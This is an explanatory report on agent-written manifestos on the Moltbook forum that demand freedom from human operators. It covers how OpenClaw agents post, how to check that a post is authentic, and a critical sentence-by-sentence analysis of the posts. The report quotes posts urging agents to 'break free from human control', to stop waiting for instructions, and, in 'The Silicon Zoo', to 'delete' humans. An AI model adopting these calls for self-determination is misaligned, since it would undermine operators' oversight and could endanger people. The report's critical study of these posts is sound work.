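# Agent-written manifestos demanding autonomy from human operators

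## Agents, their operators and the places where they post

Since January 2026, AI agents with accounts on agent-only internet forums have posted texts calling for freedom from the people who run them. The best-known of these forums is Moltbook, a site laid out like Reddit, where agents post and humans are only supposed to read. One of the shortest texts went up there on 31 January, three days after the site opened: "Karma for Karma – do good not bad – AI Agents United – No more humans". (Karma is the site's running score of votes.) In *When Agents Talk*, security researchers at 10a Labs (2026) attributed 5,295 posts with this slogan to two accounts, 4,999 of them within one minute, and thought one operator probably controlled both.

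Someone who saw that line in a screenshot could not tell from the words who wrote it or whether a person had asked for it. Both depend on how agents come to post.

### Agents and operators

An agent is a language model running in a program that lets it act over many steps, such as reading a page, running a command, editing a file or publishing a post. A chatbot, by contrast, produces an answer and stops. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, from Bau Lab at Northeastern University, explains that an agent on OpenClaw, the program behind most Moltbook accounts, has its own files and memory and keeps running when nobody is talking to it.

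The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published OpenClaw in November 2025. It has had several names, including Clawdbot and Moltbot, which are the source of the lobster jokes on Moltbook. The program runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as Signal or Discord. It connects to an outside model, such as Claude, DeepSeek or one of OpenAI's GPT models, for reasoning and writing.

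The operator is the person who sets up an agent, pays for it and can instruct it. Operators choose the model, decide which accounts and files the agent can access, and write or accept the text files that describe its character. Agents on Moltbook often call their operator "my human". One operator can run many agents. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reported about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.6 million registered agents.

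### How an agent joins Moltbook

An operator gets an agent onto Moltbook by sending it a link to the site's skill file, a page of instructions that the agent downloads and follows. The software developer Willison (2026) described this procedure in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, two days after the site launched.

The agent registers by sending the site a name and a one-line description. The site returns a claim link, a short code and an API key, a secret string that the agent must include in every later request. The agent passes the link to its operator, who posts a verification message on X to activate the account. According to an early version of the skill file, preserved in Playbooks' *moltbook skill*, this step is meant to limit each X account to one bot and make a human answerable for the bot's behaviour. A later copy, ClawHub's *moltbook*, adds an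 email check before the post on X.

The claim ties an account to a person, but it does not show who writes the posts, because anyone with the API key can publish under the agent's name.

### One heartbeat

Between conversations, an OpenClaw agent is idle until a timer called the heartbeat wakes it. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026), documentation from the month Moltbook opened, gives a default interval of 30 minutes. A heartbeat can include a visit to Moltbook.

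1. The agent wakes. OpenClaw sends the model a standard message, in the same form as a message from the operator, with instructions to read a file named HEARTBEAT.md, consider outstanding tasks and now and then check on the human.
2. If the operator or the agent has added Moltbook to that file, and at least four hours have passed since the last visit, the agent downloads a further set of instructions from Moltbook. The later copy of the skill file cuts the four hours to 30 minutes.
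3. The agent checks its private messages and reads the feed of recent posts.
4. It decides what to do. According to a summary of the routine in Glama's *Moltbook*, it should consider a new post if more than a day has gone by since its last one, and may also comment, vote or follow another account.
5. If it decides to post, it sends a title and a text to a submolt, one of the site's topic boards.
6. It records the time of the visit and goes back to sleep.

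A log from ChatBotKit, a vendor of software for building agents, records a scheduled run of this kind on a system other than OpenClaw. The agent fetched its standing instructions, read the skill file, opened its dashboard and checked new comments on two of its own posts. It then wrote replies and looked through popular posts for some to upvote. It spent most of the visit on other agents' remarks, which fits the later skill file's advice that replying is usually worth more than posting.

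The wake-up message is itself a prompt, so no heartbeat post is strictly unprompted. For judging authorship, a more useful definition of "unprompted" is that no human asked for that post or its theme. Even this is a matter of degree, since an operator may have asked for something similar weeks earlier.

Operators need not be watching when their agents post. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, a later version of the documentation, describes a default setting that sends heartbeat messages to no chat. The security scan in ClawHub's *Molt Skills* includes a warning that an agent with this routine could act in public without its user reviewing each action. Operators can also ask for a post without waiting for the timer. The early skill file has a section headed "Your Human Can Ask Anytime", with sample requests such as a post about what the agent and its operator did that day.

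### The persona file and the skill file

SOUL.md, the persona file, is one of the two text files that most directly affect what an agent posts. It describes the agent's character and beliefs. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* opens with the lines "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." It encourages the agent to have opinions, to disagree and to find things amusing or boring. It also describes the agent as a guest in someone's life and instructs it to check before taking public actions nobody asked for.

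A belief in SOUL.md, the agent's persona file, may have been written by the operator, come with the template, or been added by the agent when invited to revise the file. 10a Labs treats SOUL.md as human-written and concludes that the operator determines what the agent believes, which will often be right. But the template ends by inviting the agent to update the file as it learns who it is, provided it tells the user. OpenClaw also supplies a prompt that an operator can use to have the agent rewrite its own SOUL.md with strong opinions and nothing that sounds corporate.

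The skill file, SKILL.md, comes from the forum. Most of it covers the commands for posting, commenting, voting, searching and creating a submolt, and the limits on how often an agent may do each. The rest is closer to etiquette, and both copies end with a list of ideas to try. The later list includes sharing something the agent helped its human with and asking for advice on a tricky problem. Neither list includes making demands of operators, though the early one includes starting discussions about AI topics.

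### Moltbook from January to late 2026

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026. Huamani reported that Schlicht had wanted an agent to do more than answer email, and that he built the site with that agent as a place where bots could spend "SPARE TIME with their own kind". On 30 January, Willison saw 32,912 agents and 3,130 posts listed on the site's counter. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that by 31 January the site was receiving nearly 43,000 posts a day.

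Also on 31 January, 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* revealed a fault that let anyone post as any agent. The site went offline and came back about 44 hours later, on 3 February, with every agent's key reset. Li gives both 31 January and 1 February as the start of the shutdown, but only 1 February fits a gap of 44 hours.

Later in February Moltbook introduced a test meant to keep humans out, a CAPTCHA in reverse. Before a post becomes visible, its sender must solve an arithmetic problem hidden in scrambled text. In the skill file's example, a lobster swims at twenty metres and slows by five, and the answer is 15.00. The sender has five minutes to answer, and the account is suspended after ten failures in a row. A language model can read the scrambled text easily, but a person can also work it out with patience, or have a model solve it and then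 publish whatever text they like. 10a Labs therefore considers the test possible to bypass, and passing it is only weak evidence that an agent wrote the post.

Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March for an undisclosed sum and moved the site's team into its Superintelligence Labs. Growth had nearly stopped by then or soon after. The site had 2,888,068 registered agents on 29 April and 2,895,874 on 6 June, a gain of under 8,000 in more than five weeks, compared with over 150,000 in its first three days. Of the June total, 206,839 (about 7%) were human-verified.

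Moltbook was still running in late 2026. The October revision of *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. The number of active agents is much closer to the number of verified accounts than to the number of registered ones, and it is the better guide to how many agents have taken part.

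Other forums have followed, with different rules. In August the writer Howard Rheingold drew attention to one named 1F916, which has no accounts and identifies each agent only by its key. According to its front page, as quoted by Rheingold (2026), nothing stops a human "from posting by hand". Rheingold prefers to call the participants "bots" because he thinks "agent" implies agency.

### Simulated societies

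Researchers also study groups of agents in simulated societies, where they place many agents in a shared artificial world and record what happens. An early example is the 2023 Stanford experiment with 25 agents in a controlled setting, which Li contrasts with Moltbook. In a simulation, researchers write or choose every prompt, so they know what each agent had read when it wrote something. They can keep a full record, including the agents that stayed silent, and run the same world again with one instruction changed. On an open forum, outsiders see the post, account name, time and votes, but not the persona file or the operator's messages, which stay on the operator's machine. Simulations are therefore better for finding out what causes an agent to write a manifesto, but they cannot show what caused a particular post on Moltbook, where operators have motives such as playing jokes, promoting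 products and selling cryptocurrency.

### What counts as a manifesto

A manifesto here is a public text in an agent's name that states a grievance or principle about agents as a group and calls for a change in their standing. An agent's complaint about one spreadsheet does not qualify because it concerns a single job. Nor does a long meditation on machine consciousness, unless it also asks for something. "AI Agents United – No more humans" is a borderline case. It refers to agents as a group and appears to call for an end to humans, but it offers no argument and leaves unclear what would change for agents.

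Three demands recur in the manifestos, alone or together. Self-determination means that agents choose their own goals. Freedom from assigned work is a more modest demand that agents may refuse, limit or choose the tasks humans give them, whatever their goals. Self-ownership means that agents control their own identity, money, memory or running costs. It has a practical side that the other two lack, because an OpenClaw agent's memory consists of files on somebody's computer and somebody pays for its model. An operator can end the agent by deleting the files or no longer paying for the model.

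Posts about autonomy make up a small part of the forum. When 10a Labs sorted 4,943 heavily commented posts by topic, it found 18 on sovereign agent infrastructure, 15 on asking permission versus autonomy and 13 on freedom of choice, compared with 294 on long-term memory. The topic labels don't show what position a post takes, so some of the posts about autonomy may argue against it.

### Two senses of "autonomous"

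Writers covering Moltbook use the word "autonomous" to describe both what a text demands and how it was produced. 10a Labs uses both senses in one report, describing "autonomy debates" as a topic of discussion and agents as "not fully autonomous" because humans configure them. 404 Media described the site as a place where agents interact "independently of human control". The same article reported a fault that let anyone take control of the agents. A reader who confuses the two senses will take a demand for autonomy as proof that its author already has some.

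It is clearer to use "autonomy" for what a manifesto demands and "unprompted" for how it originated. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, supposed that some operators tell an agent to post about whatever it wants, others name a topic, and others supply the text word for word. Any of these approaches could produce a manifesto. Agents also do things nobody asked for without demanding anything. In February 2026 a computer science student who had told an OpenClaw agent to explore sites such as Moltbook found that it had made him a profile on a dating service and was screening possible matches.

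## Checking that a manifesto was really posted

Many of the Moltbook posts that alarmed people in early 2026 reached them as screenshots on X. Anyone can fake a screenshot, and even a genuine one usually omits the details a reader needs to trace the post. The first step is therefore to confirm that the text was posted from the named account.

### Fabricated and planted screenshots

Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked into the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. In a post quoted by 9to5Mac, Stewart reported that two led to the accounts of people marketing AI messaging apps, and that the third showed "a post that doesn't exist". Reason (2026) reports that one of the marketers' bots had suggested that agents create their own language, while its owner was selling an app for messages between AIs.

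A search of Moltbook's records would find the posts in all the screenshots except the third. The marketers' posts were really on the site, and Stewart discovered their commercial purpose only by checking who owned the accounts.

Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* lists other popular fakes. In one, an agent appeared to publish its human's credit card details. Another purported to show a test that agents had devised to keep humans out, which required 10,000 clicks in less than a second. Platformer also describes screenshots shared by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as fake. In them, an agent called for spaces that humans could not observe. Business Today (2026), summarising an investigation by MIT Technology Review, reports that a human pretending to be a bot wrote that post. If so, the post was really published, but an agent did not write it. A reader who sees a manifesto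 called "fake" therefore has to check whether the writer means that it was never posted or that a human wrote it.

### Posting by hand

The commands in Moltbook's skill file work just as well when a human types them. In early February, Wired reporter Reece Rogers copied them to get onto the site and posted as an agent. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report from the cloud security company Wiz, found that one basic web request was enough to publish a post. At that time the site had no way to tell an AI from a human with a script.

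### The exposed database

The security researcher Jameson O'Reilly found the fault, made public by 404 Media, that let outsiders post as any agent. Wiz discovered it independently.

Moltbook stored its data on Supabase, a hosted database service, and the code of its web pages contained a Supabase key. Including the key there is normal, and it is safe if the database has rules about which records each visitor may read or change. Moltbook had no such rules, so the key gave any visitor access to the whole database, including the API keys of every registered agent.

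People could change an existing Moltbook post without an agent's API key. Gal Nagli of Wiz replaced the title and text of a popular post with the words "@galnagli - responsible disclosure test". According to Wiz's timeline, Moltbook blocked access to the agents' keys at 23:29 UTC on 31 January but did not block such edits until 00:44 on 1 February. It secured the last exposed database tables at 01:00.

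The count of about 17,000 human owners also comes from this database. Wiz compared it with the 1.5 million registered agents, which gives an average of 88 per owner. That average is a poor guide to what a typical owner ran, because Nagli told Huamani that he had directed his own agent to register a million accounts. If the 1.5 million includes those accounts, the rest average about 29 per owner. Either average is high enough that several accounts posting similar manifestos may well belong to one person.

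### The check in order

1. **Find the post's identifier.** Every Moltbook post has a unique string of 36 characters, which appears in its web address. A title or a quoted sentence is not enough to single out a post. In the collection that *Behind the Prompt* (2026) analyses, 32.9% of posts were duplicates with identical titles and bodies.

2. **Match it in an independent snapshot.** A snapshot is a saved copy of forum data, and it should come from someone with no stake in the post. The wording has to match as well as the identifier. Most of these copies come from Moltbook's own data interface, so two that agree confirm what the site was publishing, but they cannot rule out tampering in the database behind it.

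3. **Record the author's identifier, the time, the submolt and the vote counts.** The author's name is weaker evidence than the identifier, since whoever registers an account chooses its name. One popular account was called donaldtrump and introduced itself as the US president. Vote counts need the date of the copy beside them, because they keep changing and voters could inflate them.

4. **Look for later edits.** This means comparing the earliest available copy with later ones, and with any quotations in news reports or other posts from the same day.

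5. **Note whether the date falls in the takeover period.** An outsider who had copied an agent's key could go on using it after Wiz's fixes, until Moltbook issued a new one. The risk of impersonation therefore lasted from the site's launch until the key reset, which Li's account places on 3 February.

### Public research datasets

Several research groups have released or described collections large enough for the second step. *Behind the Prompt*, *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) and *Autoreflection* (2026) use collections that cover the first two weeks. Xirui Li compiled the one used in *Autoreflection*. The collection in *MoltNet* (2026) covers the first month. Those in *Form Without Function* (2026), *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) and *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) extend into March or April.

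| Source | Period in 2026 | Posts | Useful contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* | to 4 February | 122,438 | Identifiers, submolts, upvotes and nested comments |
| *Autoreflection* | 27 January to 8 February | 290,251 | 1.8 million comments; times to a fraction of a second |
| *Behind the Prompt* | 28 January to 8 February | 370,737 | 3.9 million comments; about half of all posts in the period |
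| *MoltNet* | first month | 1,044,455 | Vote histories and details of owners' X accounts |
| *Form Without Function* | 27 January to 9 March | 1,312,238 | 6.7 million comments; markers for deleted posts, spam and verification |
| *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* | 27 January to 29 March | about 2.2 million | About 93% of all posts and 79% of comments |
| Gautam and colleagues | 27 January to 14 April | 2,615,098 | 1.2 million comments; agent profiles with owners' X names |

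Which collection is most suitable depends on what is in doubt. Owners' X accounts would help with a case like Stewart's marketers, and the marker for deleted posts is useful when a link to a manifesto no longer works.

A post's absence from one collection is weak evidence that it never existed. *Interaction Theater* (2026) merged three public datasets, the largest of which had 668,410 posts. Another, an early release of the Observatory Archive, had 213,924, but nearly three in five of those (125,618) were in neither of the other two. Coverage also varies by day. Gautam and colleagues estimate that their collector caught fewer than 10% of the posts made on 9 February, when activity surged, but nearly all of those made in March and April.

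Their archive also does not track edits to posts. When the collector fetches a post again, the new version replaces the old one, so a reader would need an older release of the archive, or another group's copy, to see the earlier wording.

### The aidaemon snapshot

A much smaller snapshot, which is easier to consult, is included in version 0.2.1 of *aidaemon*, an open-source package for running a personal agent in the background and controlling it through the messaging app Telegram. The file, available online at Docs.rs, contains 100 Moltbook posts ranked by upvotes, dating from 29 January to the early hours of 4 February. Each entry gives the full text, post and author IDs, time, submolt, votes and number of comments.

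The file includes many of the best-known manifestos, but only because they had high vote counts. The lowest-ranked post has 1,075 upvotes, so a manifesto with fewer would not appear. The file has no comment text, so readers cannot tell from it whether other agents agreed, objected or posted advertisements in reply. It also does not mark edited posts.

An account named evil posted "THE AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE" (identifier beginning 34809c74) to the general submolt at 23:42 UTC on 30 January. A saved copy shows 112,194 upvotes and 768 downvotes. The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, quoted lines from the manifesto and reproduced its four article headings while it was among the day's top posts. These match the saved copy, so a later rewrite is unlikely. But the post predates the database fix, so an outsider with evil's key could have published it.

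The post that Nagli overwrote, whose identifier begins 74b073fd, is harder to check. The snapshot lists it under the account Shellraiser with its original time, 06:09 UTC on 31 January, but the text is Nagli's test message. Someone who matched only the identifier, author and time would attribute Nagli's words to Shellraiser.

Two other posts in the file help identify the original content of the overwritten entry. Both date from shortly after 13:00 UTC on 31 January. One is a ranking of the day's top posts, headed by a Shellraiser manifesto called "A Message" with 316,480 upvotes. The other is a complaint about a post with 316k upvotes that contained the words "you will all work for me." The overwritten entry has 317,295 upvotes, so it is almost certainly the same post. The Express Tribune gave its title as "A message from Shellraiser". Wiz reported that Moltbook deleted the test message within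 a few hours, but it was still in the data three days later.

The snapshot also casts doubt on the date of the key reset. It contains at least 19 posts timed on 2 February, several of them calling for freedom from human control, but by Li's dates the site was offline that whole day. Either the shutdown was partial or Li's dates are wrong. If the dates are wrong, the reset may not have happened on 3 February either. It is safer to assume that an impersonator could have written any post made up to the end of 3 February.

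### What a successful check proves

Passing the check confirms that a post appeared on Moltbook with that wording and under that account. If the post dates from the takeover period, the check cannot confirm that the account's usual holder published it.

Checking that a manifesto was really posted does not confirm anything it describes. Tech Brew (2026) mentions a viral post in which an agent recounted a conversation with its human creator that had never happened. A manifesto that cites mistreatment by an operator could likewise describe events that never happened.

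Above all, a match does not show who wrote the text. The Daily Dot reported on an X user who published screenshots of themselves directing a bot to post a plan to "overthrow humanity". Such a post would pass every step, as would one written through MoltBird, a program that its maker advertised on Moltbook on 3 February as an easy way for humans to join. *Behind the Prompt* and Gautam and colleagues describe Moltbook's posters as exclusively AI agents, but their collections would include such posts.

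## Reading the posts that call for freedom from human control

The Docs.rs snapshot contains eight short posts that call on agents to free themselves from human control and choose their own goals. Three are in English, two in Chinese, and one each in Spanish, Russian and Dutch. Five accounts posted them within 32 hours on 2 and 3 February. The English titles all begin with "Awakening" and the Spanish one with "Despertar" ("awakening"), so this report calls the group "the Awakening posts". The account "evil" had published a longer and angrier text, "The Silicon Zoo", on 31 January.

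Many other posts share this vocabulary without making the same demand. The largest theme in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* is introspection about sentience, autonomy and agents' status as conscious beings, at 30.87% of posts. Shellraiser and KingMolt, two of the most upvoted accounts in the snapshot, announced that they would rule over other agents, which is nearly the opposite of a call for freedom. Shellraiser described agents who resisted as "clinging to their illusion of autonomy".

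The closest candidate for a ninth post is "$SHIPYARD - We Did Not Come Here to Obey", from 31 January. Its author complains that humans built agents to wait for instructions "like a dog waiting for a whistle", and declares that agents are no longer tools. The post then promotes a cryptocurrency token and ends with the details needed to buy it. It is better to count it as an advertisement, and to read any such post to the end before deciding what its author is demanding.

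### Six questions for each post

A coding scheme is a fixed set of questions that a reader puts to every text in a group, so that the answers can be compared. Six questions are enough for these posts:

1. Whom does the author address: other agents, a particular operator, AI companies or humans in general?
2. What is the grievance?
3. What ability does the author claim for agents?
4. What is the demand, meaning the change the author wants in agents' standing?
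5. What does the author ask readers to do?
6. What does the author say about humans?

"Author" means whoever wrote the words, human or agent. Demands are easily confused with calls to action. "Agents should set their own goals" is a demand, while "decline the next task your human gives you" is a call to action.

*How Agents Represent Humans* (Xu, Wu and Chang, 2026) uses a good rule for rhetorical questions, which is to count one as a general claim about people only if it takes that claim for granted. The study had a language model, GPT-5.1, judge whether each of 17,343 sentences about humans, taken from more than a million Moltbook posts, made such a claim. About 25% of the sentences found by searching for question patterns did, compared with 70% of those found by searching for plain generalisations. A reader who treats every rhetorical question as an assertion will therefore find many claims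 that the author did not quite make.

Coding also involves judgement. When three people classified the same sample of sentences by type of claim, they agreed about 75% of the time. Anyone coding a manifesto for a serious purpose should have a second person code it independently.

The table applies the six questions to the Awakening posts and "The Silicon Zoo", with foreign titles in English.

| Post | Addressed to | Grievance | Ability claimed | Demand | Action asked for | Humans |
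|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Awakening Code: Breaking Free from Human Chains" | Agents, as "we" | Collaboration is really control | Fast learning; better thinking than humans | Freedom from human control | Question assumptions, rise up | Controlling, less able |
| "Awakening to Autonomy" | Agents, as "we" | Cooperation hides control | Creativity, a unique perspective | Independence, own agendas | Question assumptions, dream | Controlling |
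| "Awakening Code" | "You", invited to join | Rigid programming and oversight | Thought, innovation | Own destinies, then partnership | Join a revolution | Narrow in outlook |
| "The Road to Autonomy" (Chinese) | "You" and "we" | Design for tasks, not for thought | None stated outright | True autonomy | Stop waiting for instructions | Controlling |
| "AI's Breakthrough" (Chinese) | Agents, as "we" | Merely carrying out commands | Unlimited potential | To be their own masters | Change the code together | Masters |
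| "Awakening to the Silent Book" (Spanish) | Agents, as "we" | Programming shapes their thoughts | Thought and action | Free decisions | Rethink priorities | Served by AI |
| "Hostages of Freedom" (Russian) | Agents, as "we" | Creators set their goals | Analysis; own views and desires | Own goals | Take risks, experiment | May not know better |
| "Freedom or Script?" (Dutch) | Agents, as "we" | A life of following scripts | Perhaps choosing a path | Independence, then partnership | Leave the scripts | Possible partners |
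| "The Silicon Zoo" | Agents on Moltbook | Humans watch them for fun | Ending the "carbon era" | Freedom from humans | Stop performing | Parasites |

All eight Awakening posts demand self-determination. The two Chinese posts urge agents not to wait for instructions, which comes close to demanding freedom from assigned work, but neither tells agents to refuse instructions. None of the eight demands self-ownership. "Awakening Code" and "Freedom or Script?" end with the hope of a partnership with humans, which fits poorly with breaking free because partners usually accept some limits on what they may do.

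The last column is unusual for Moltbook. Xu and colleagues sorted 5,248 judgements of humans into competence, morality, friendliness and autonomy. Of these, 68.5% were about competence, and more than three quarters of those were negative, so the most common complaint was that humans are bad at something. The Awakening authors write less about human failings and mostly object that humans are in charge.

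### One post, sentence by sentence

"Awakening Code: Breaking Free from Human Chains" has 16 sentences and contains nearly everything found in the other seven.

1. The author describes agents as "designed to assist, to augment, and to obey". The first two verbs could describe any software product, and "obey" introduces the grievance.
2. "But at what cost?" The author never names one.
3. "Collaboration", in quotation marks, is "little more than a euphemism for control". This is the central accusation, and no example follows.
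4. Programming supposedly keeps agents from ever questioning human decisions. That is doubtful on Moltbook, where OpenClaw's standard persona file encourages agents to disagree.
5. The author asks what happens when someone cuts "the puppeteer's strings". The image works against the argument, since a puppet without strings collapses.
6. Agents are "capable of learning, adapting, and evolving at an exponential rate". This is the main claim of ability.
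7. Their cognitive abilities "far surpass" those of humans. The author mentions no task or test.
8. Why, the author asks, do agents keep to "a predetermined script"? The question takes for granted that they do.
9. Why do they keep up the illusion that their collaboration is independent? Part of the blame now falls on the agents.
10. The answer lies in "our own design – or lack thereof". Too much design and too little would be different complaints.
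11. Algorithms, logic gates and programming languages "dictate our every move". Humans have dropped out of the grievance. What remains is computation itself, and no operator could free an agent from that without switching it off.
12. It is time to "shatter the status quo".
13. It is also time to wake from a "coding-induced slumber".
14. Agents must reject the idea that autonomy is "a luxury reserved for humans alone". This is the nearest the author comes to stating a principle.
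15. The demand itself is to "break free from human control and forge our own destiny".
16. Agents can stay shackled or rise up to "reclaim our true potential". "Reclaim" implies that they once had it, but the author does not explain when.

The biggest problem is the claim in sentence 11 that code dictates an agent's every move. If that is true, code also dictates whether the agent wakes up, and there is no point in urging it to choose. If agents have some choice, the claim is an exaggeration, and the author needs to explain how much control humans really have.

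### Moves that recur

Every author in the group writes as "we", and none explains who agreed to be included. "The Road to Autonomy" opens, in literal translation, with "I am AI agents from different groups of people", which accidentally presents one speaker as many.

Two metaphors, captivity and sleep, recur in the posts. All three English posts mention chains or shackles, one Chinese post uses the English word "shackles" mid-sentence, the other Chinese post refers to slaves, and the Russian title refers to hostages. Four of the posts take their titles from sleep. Captivity implies that agents already want to leave, while sleep implies that they have not yet formed a wish that anyone could frustrate. Posts that use both metaphors should explain what the agents want now, before they wake, and most do not.

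Not counting titles, the Awakening posts contain 23 questions, with at least one in each post. Many of these questions assert nothing under the rule used by Xu and colleagues. "Hostages of Freedom" asks what would follow if agents' creators did not know better than agents do. A reader may conclude that the creators don't know better, but the post only raises the possibility.

The posts also share wording. All three English posts mention the "status quo" and forging a path or a destiny, and two of them include the question "But at what cost?" Seven of the eight posts, all but "The Road to Autonomy", contain a statement that it is time for something. In "AI's Breakthrough", this phrase follows the English word for word, including an "it" that Chinese does not need. The Russian post has "break free from human control" in English, worded exactly as in sentence 15 above.

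That Russian post also contains a Spanish word and a Thai one, both meaning "world", and the Dutch post contains a German word. "Awakening to Autonomy" ends with a bracketed list headed "Translation options", in which the Chinese and Japanese entries are romanised syllables that do not translate the title. This mixture looks more like the output of a language model working in languages it handles badly than the mixing done by people who write in several languages. The list of translations looks like leftover text from a request, which nobody removed before posting. Similar wording could come from a shared prompt, a shared model or copying, and the texts alone cannot show which.

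The posts build up to a call to rise, but no practical step follows. Authors tell agents to question, awaken, dare, explore and dream. The most specific post, "AI's Breakthrough", invites agents to change "the code" together, but doesn't specify which code or how they would get access to it. Its author also assures agents that they need not fear losing anything and will find new worlds. This resembles the end of the *Communist Manifesto* (1848), where workers have nothing to lose but their chains and "a world to win". Marx and Engels, however, had listed ten measures earlier in the text, including a progressive income tax and free schooling.

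### From "we can learn" to "we should choose our goals"

Most of these authors rest their demand on ability. Reduced to two lines, the argument is:

- Agents can learn and adapt.
- Therefore agents should set their own goals.

The premise is only partly true. As *Autoreflection* points out, deployed models do not learn from use. A model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, stay the same until the developer releases a new version. An OpenClaw agent can change its files, though, which allows a kind of learning. The paper quotes an agent named Dominus, which reported that when it kept making the same mistake, its human would update its memory files with it. An agent that learns this way does so with human help, and hardly "at an exponential rate". Models do improve quickly from one version to the next, but developers produce those improvements through training, which the Awakening text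 treats as part of the cage.

Even if the premise were true, the conclusion would not follow, because the ability to learn is neither enough to justify self-determination nor necessary for it. A spam filter adapts to new kinds of spam every day, and nobody takes this as a reason to let it choose another purpose. A person with severe amnesia may be able to learn almost nothing new but still has the right to decide how to live.

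Claiming that agents think better than humans, and that whoever judges best should decide, would not close the gap. That principle would put the most capable agents in charge of everyone, including humans and weaker agents, and would give an agent of modest ability no claim to freedom. An author would also need evidence that agents are good at judging which goals are worth having, and skill at reaching goals that someone else has set is not evidence of that.

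A more promising addition is that agents have goals of their own. Only the author of "Hostages of Freedom" makes this claim plainly, writing that agents have their own point of view and desires. With that addition, the argument could run as follows:

1. Agents have goals of their own, which persist when prompts and persona files change.
2. Anything with goals of its own has a claim to pursue them, within limits that protect others.
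3. Human control of agents is now stricter than those limits require.
4. Therefore humans should loosen that control until it is no stricter than necessary.

This argument is valid, but each premise needs defending. The first needs evidence, such as an agent that keeps the same preferences under different instructions. The second is a moral principle that many people would accept for humans but dispute for software, particularly if nothing can go well or badly for the software. To support the third, the author would have to describe actual restrictions and show that they are stricter than safety requires. The conclusion also falls short of "break free from human control", because it leaves some control in place.

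A critic may object that an agent's goals came from its training, so they are not really its own. The usual reply is that genes and upbringing shape human goals too, and those goals still belong to the person. That is a fair reply, but it weakens the main metaphor in the Awakening posts, which describes programming as a chain. If training can give an agent goals that are truly its own, programming is not simply a chain. The posts would then need to distinguish the parts of training that hold an agent back from the parts that make it what it is, and none of them attempts this.

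The posts barely discuss harm to others. "Hostages of Freedom" asks what would follow if agents' goals were not the best ones for human society. This is the right question for anyone considering the demand, but the post does not answer it. A few lines later, it urges agents to be bold even if this means going against human expectations.

### What the posts leave out

None of the Awakening authors names an operator. They call their opponents "our creators" or "our human makers", terms that don't distinguish the company that trained the model from the person who set up the agent. An operator can rewrite a persona file but usually cannot retrain the model, while the company can retrain it but may never see the agent's instructions. Without that distinction, neither can tell from the complaint what specifically to change.

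No one refuses a particular task, either. In a post from 6 February, reproduced in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), an agent mocks manifestos, claiming that agents write them "during your human's off-hours", when there is no work to refuse, and then pretend that "this is what liberation looks like". The agent gives no evidence about the timing. Still, an agent could publish any of the Awakening posts and continue its assigned work, such as sorting email, without contradicting the post.

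The authors offer no terms either. They do not explain what agents would still do for humans, who would pay for the computing, who would answer for damage, or how anyone could correct an agent that had chosen a harmful goal. Other agents on Moltbook had shown that a post can be more definite:

- Ronin, an agent discussed in *Autoreflection*, complained that a provider's limits on requests had stopped it from functioning, and that an agent "can't decide *when* you run".
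- Sara, another agent quoted there, defined autonomy by three levels of action: safe to do alone, acceptable with care, and always to be referred to the human.
- The author of "The Bandwidth Disparity", a post in the Docs.rs snapshot, demanded that Moltbook let agents post images, as humans can elsewhere.

Each of these gives somebody something to check, accept or turn down. In *Moltbook: After The First Weekend*, Scott Alexander suggests a useful test for grievances. When an agent complains that its human makes it work on an annoying cryptocurrency site, he asks whether the complaint corresponds to a true state of affairs. A reader could ask Ronin's operator that question, but it is hard to find anyone to ask about a "web of control".

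### Comparison with human declarations

Human declarations of independence and of rights have a familiar form, which makes gaps in the agents' posts easier to see. The American Declaration of Independence (1776) states principles of equality and the consent of the governed, then lists 27 grievances against George III, records that the colonists had petitioned him without success, and announces the separation. Fifty-six delegates signed it. The Declaration of Sentiments (1848), from the women's rights convention at Seneca Falls, New York, copies the structure and some of the wording. Its grievances include laws that gave a husband his wife's wages. It was signed by 100 people.

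| Element | Declaration of Independence | Awakening posts |
|---|---|---|
| Grievances | Particular acts, such as dissolving legislatures | General conditions, such as control and programming |
| Principle | Government needs the consent of the governed | Autonomy should not be for humans alone, in one post |
| Demand | Independence, with the powers it includes | Freedom, with no powers listed |
| Signatories | 56 named delegates | One account name per post |

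The Declaration also has a different audience. It submits its facts "to a candid world", meaning outsiders it is meant to persuade. The Awakening posts address other agents, who cannot grant the demand, and do not try to convince the humans who could.

Signatures show how many people support a text and expose each of them to the consequences. A list of agents' names would show much less, since one person can run dozens of accounts. The parts a manifesto includes or lacks do not prove whether it is sincere, because humans write plenty of vague manifestos and a language model can imitate the form of a declaration on request.

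### "The Silicon Zoo" and "Total Purge"

"The Silicon Zoo" makes a better complaint than any of the Awakening posts. Its author objects that Moltbook is a zoo in which humans watch agents through "one-way glass", laugh at their crises and share screenshots on X and Reddit. This passes Alexander's test, at least as a description of what humans were doing, because the site invited people to watch and screenshots spread widely. The author's remark that humans "hold the power cord" is also fair, because an operator can shut an agent down.

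The Express Tribune reported that agents were complaining that Moltbook was a "digital cage". That phrase appears in the post "The Silicon Zoo", so the complaint may have come from one account. The post's author also claims that humans built "this submolt" to keep agents busy with the hard problem, the question of why physical processes give rise to experience. But the post appeared in the general submolt, so the author may have written it for a board about consciousness and then put it somewhere busier.

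The author asks agents to stop performing for their observers. Agents could do this at once by posting nothing, whereas they could not immediately take most of the other actions in the table. Publishing a dramatic manifesto is itself a performance. Near the end, the demand shifts from escaping humans to killing them. Agents first "seek to be free of" humans, and then the author writes that to destroy the spectators is merely to "delete" them.

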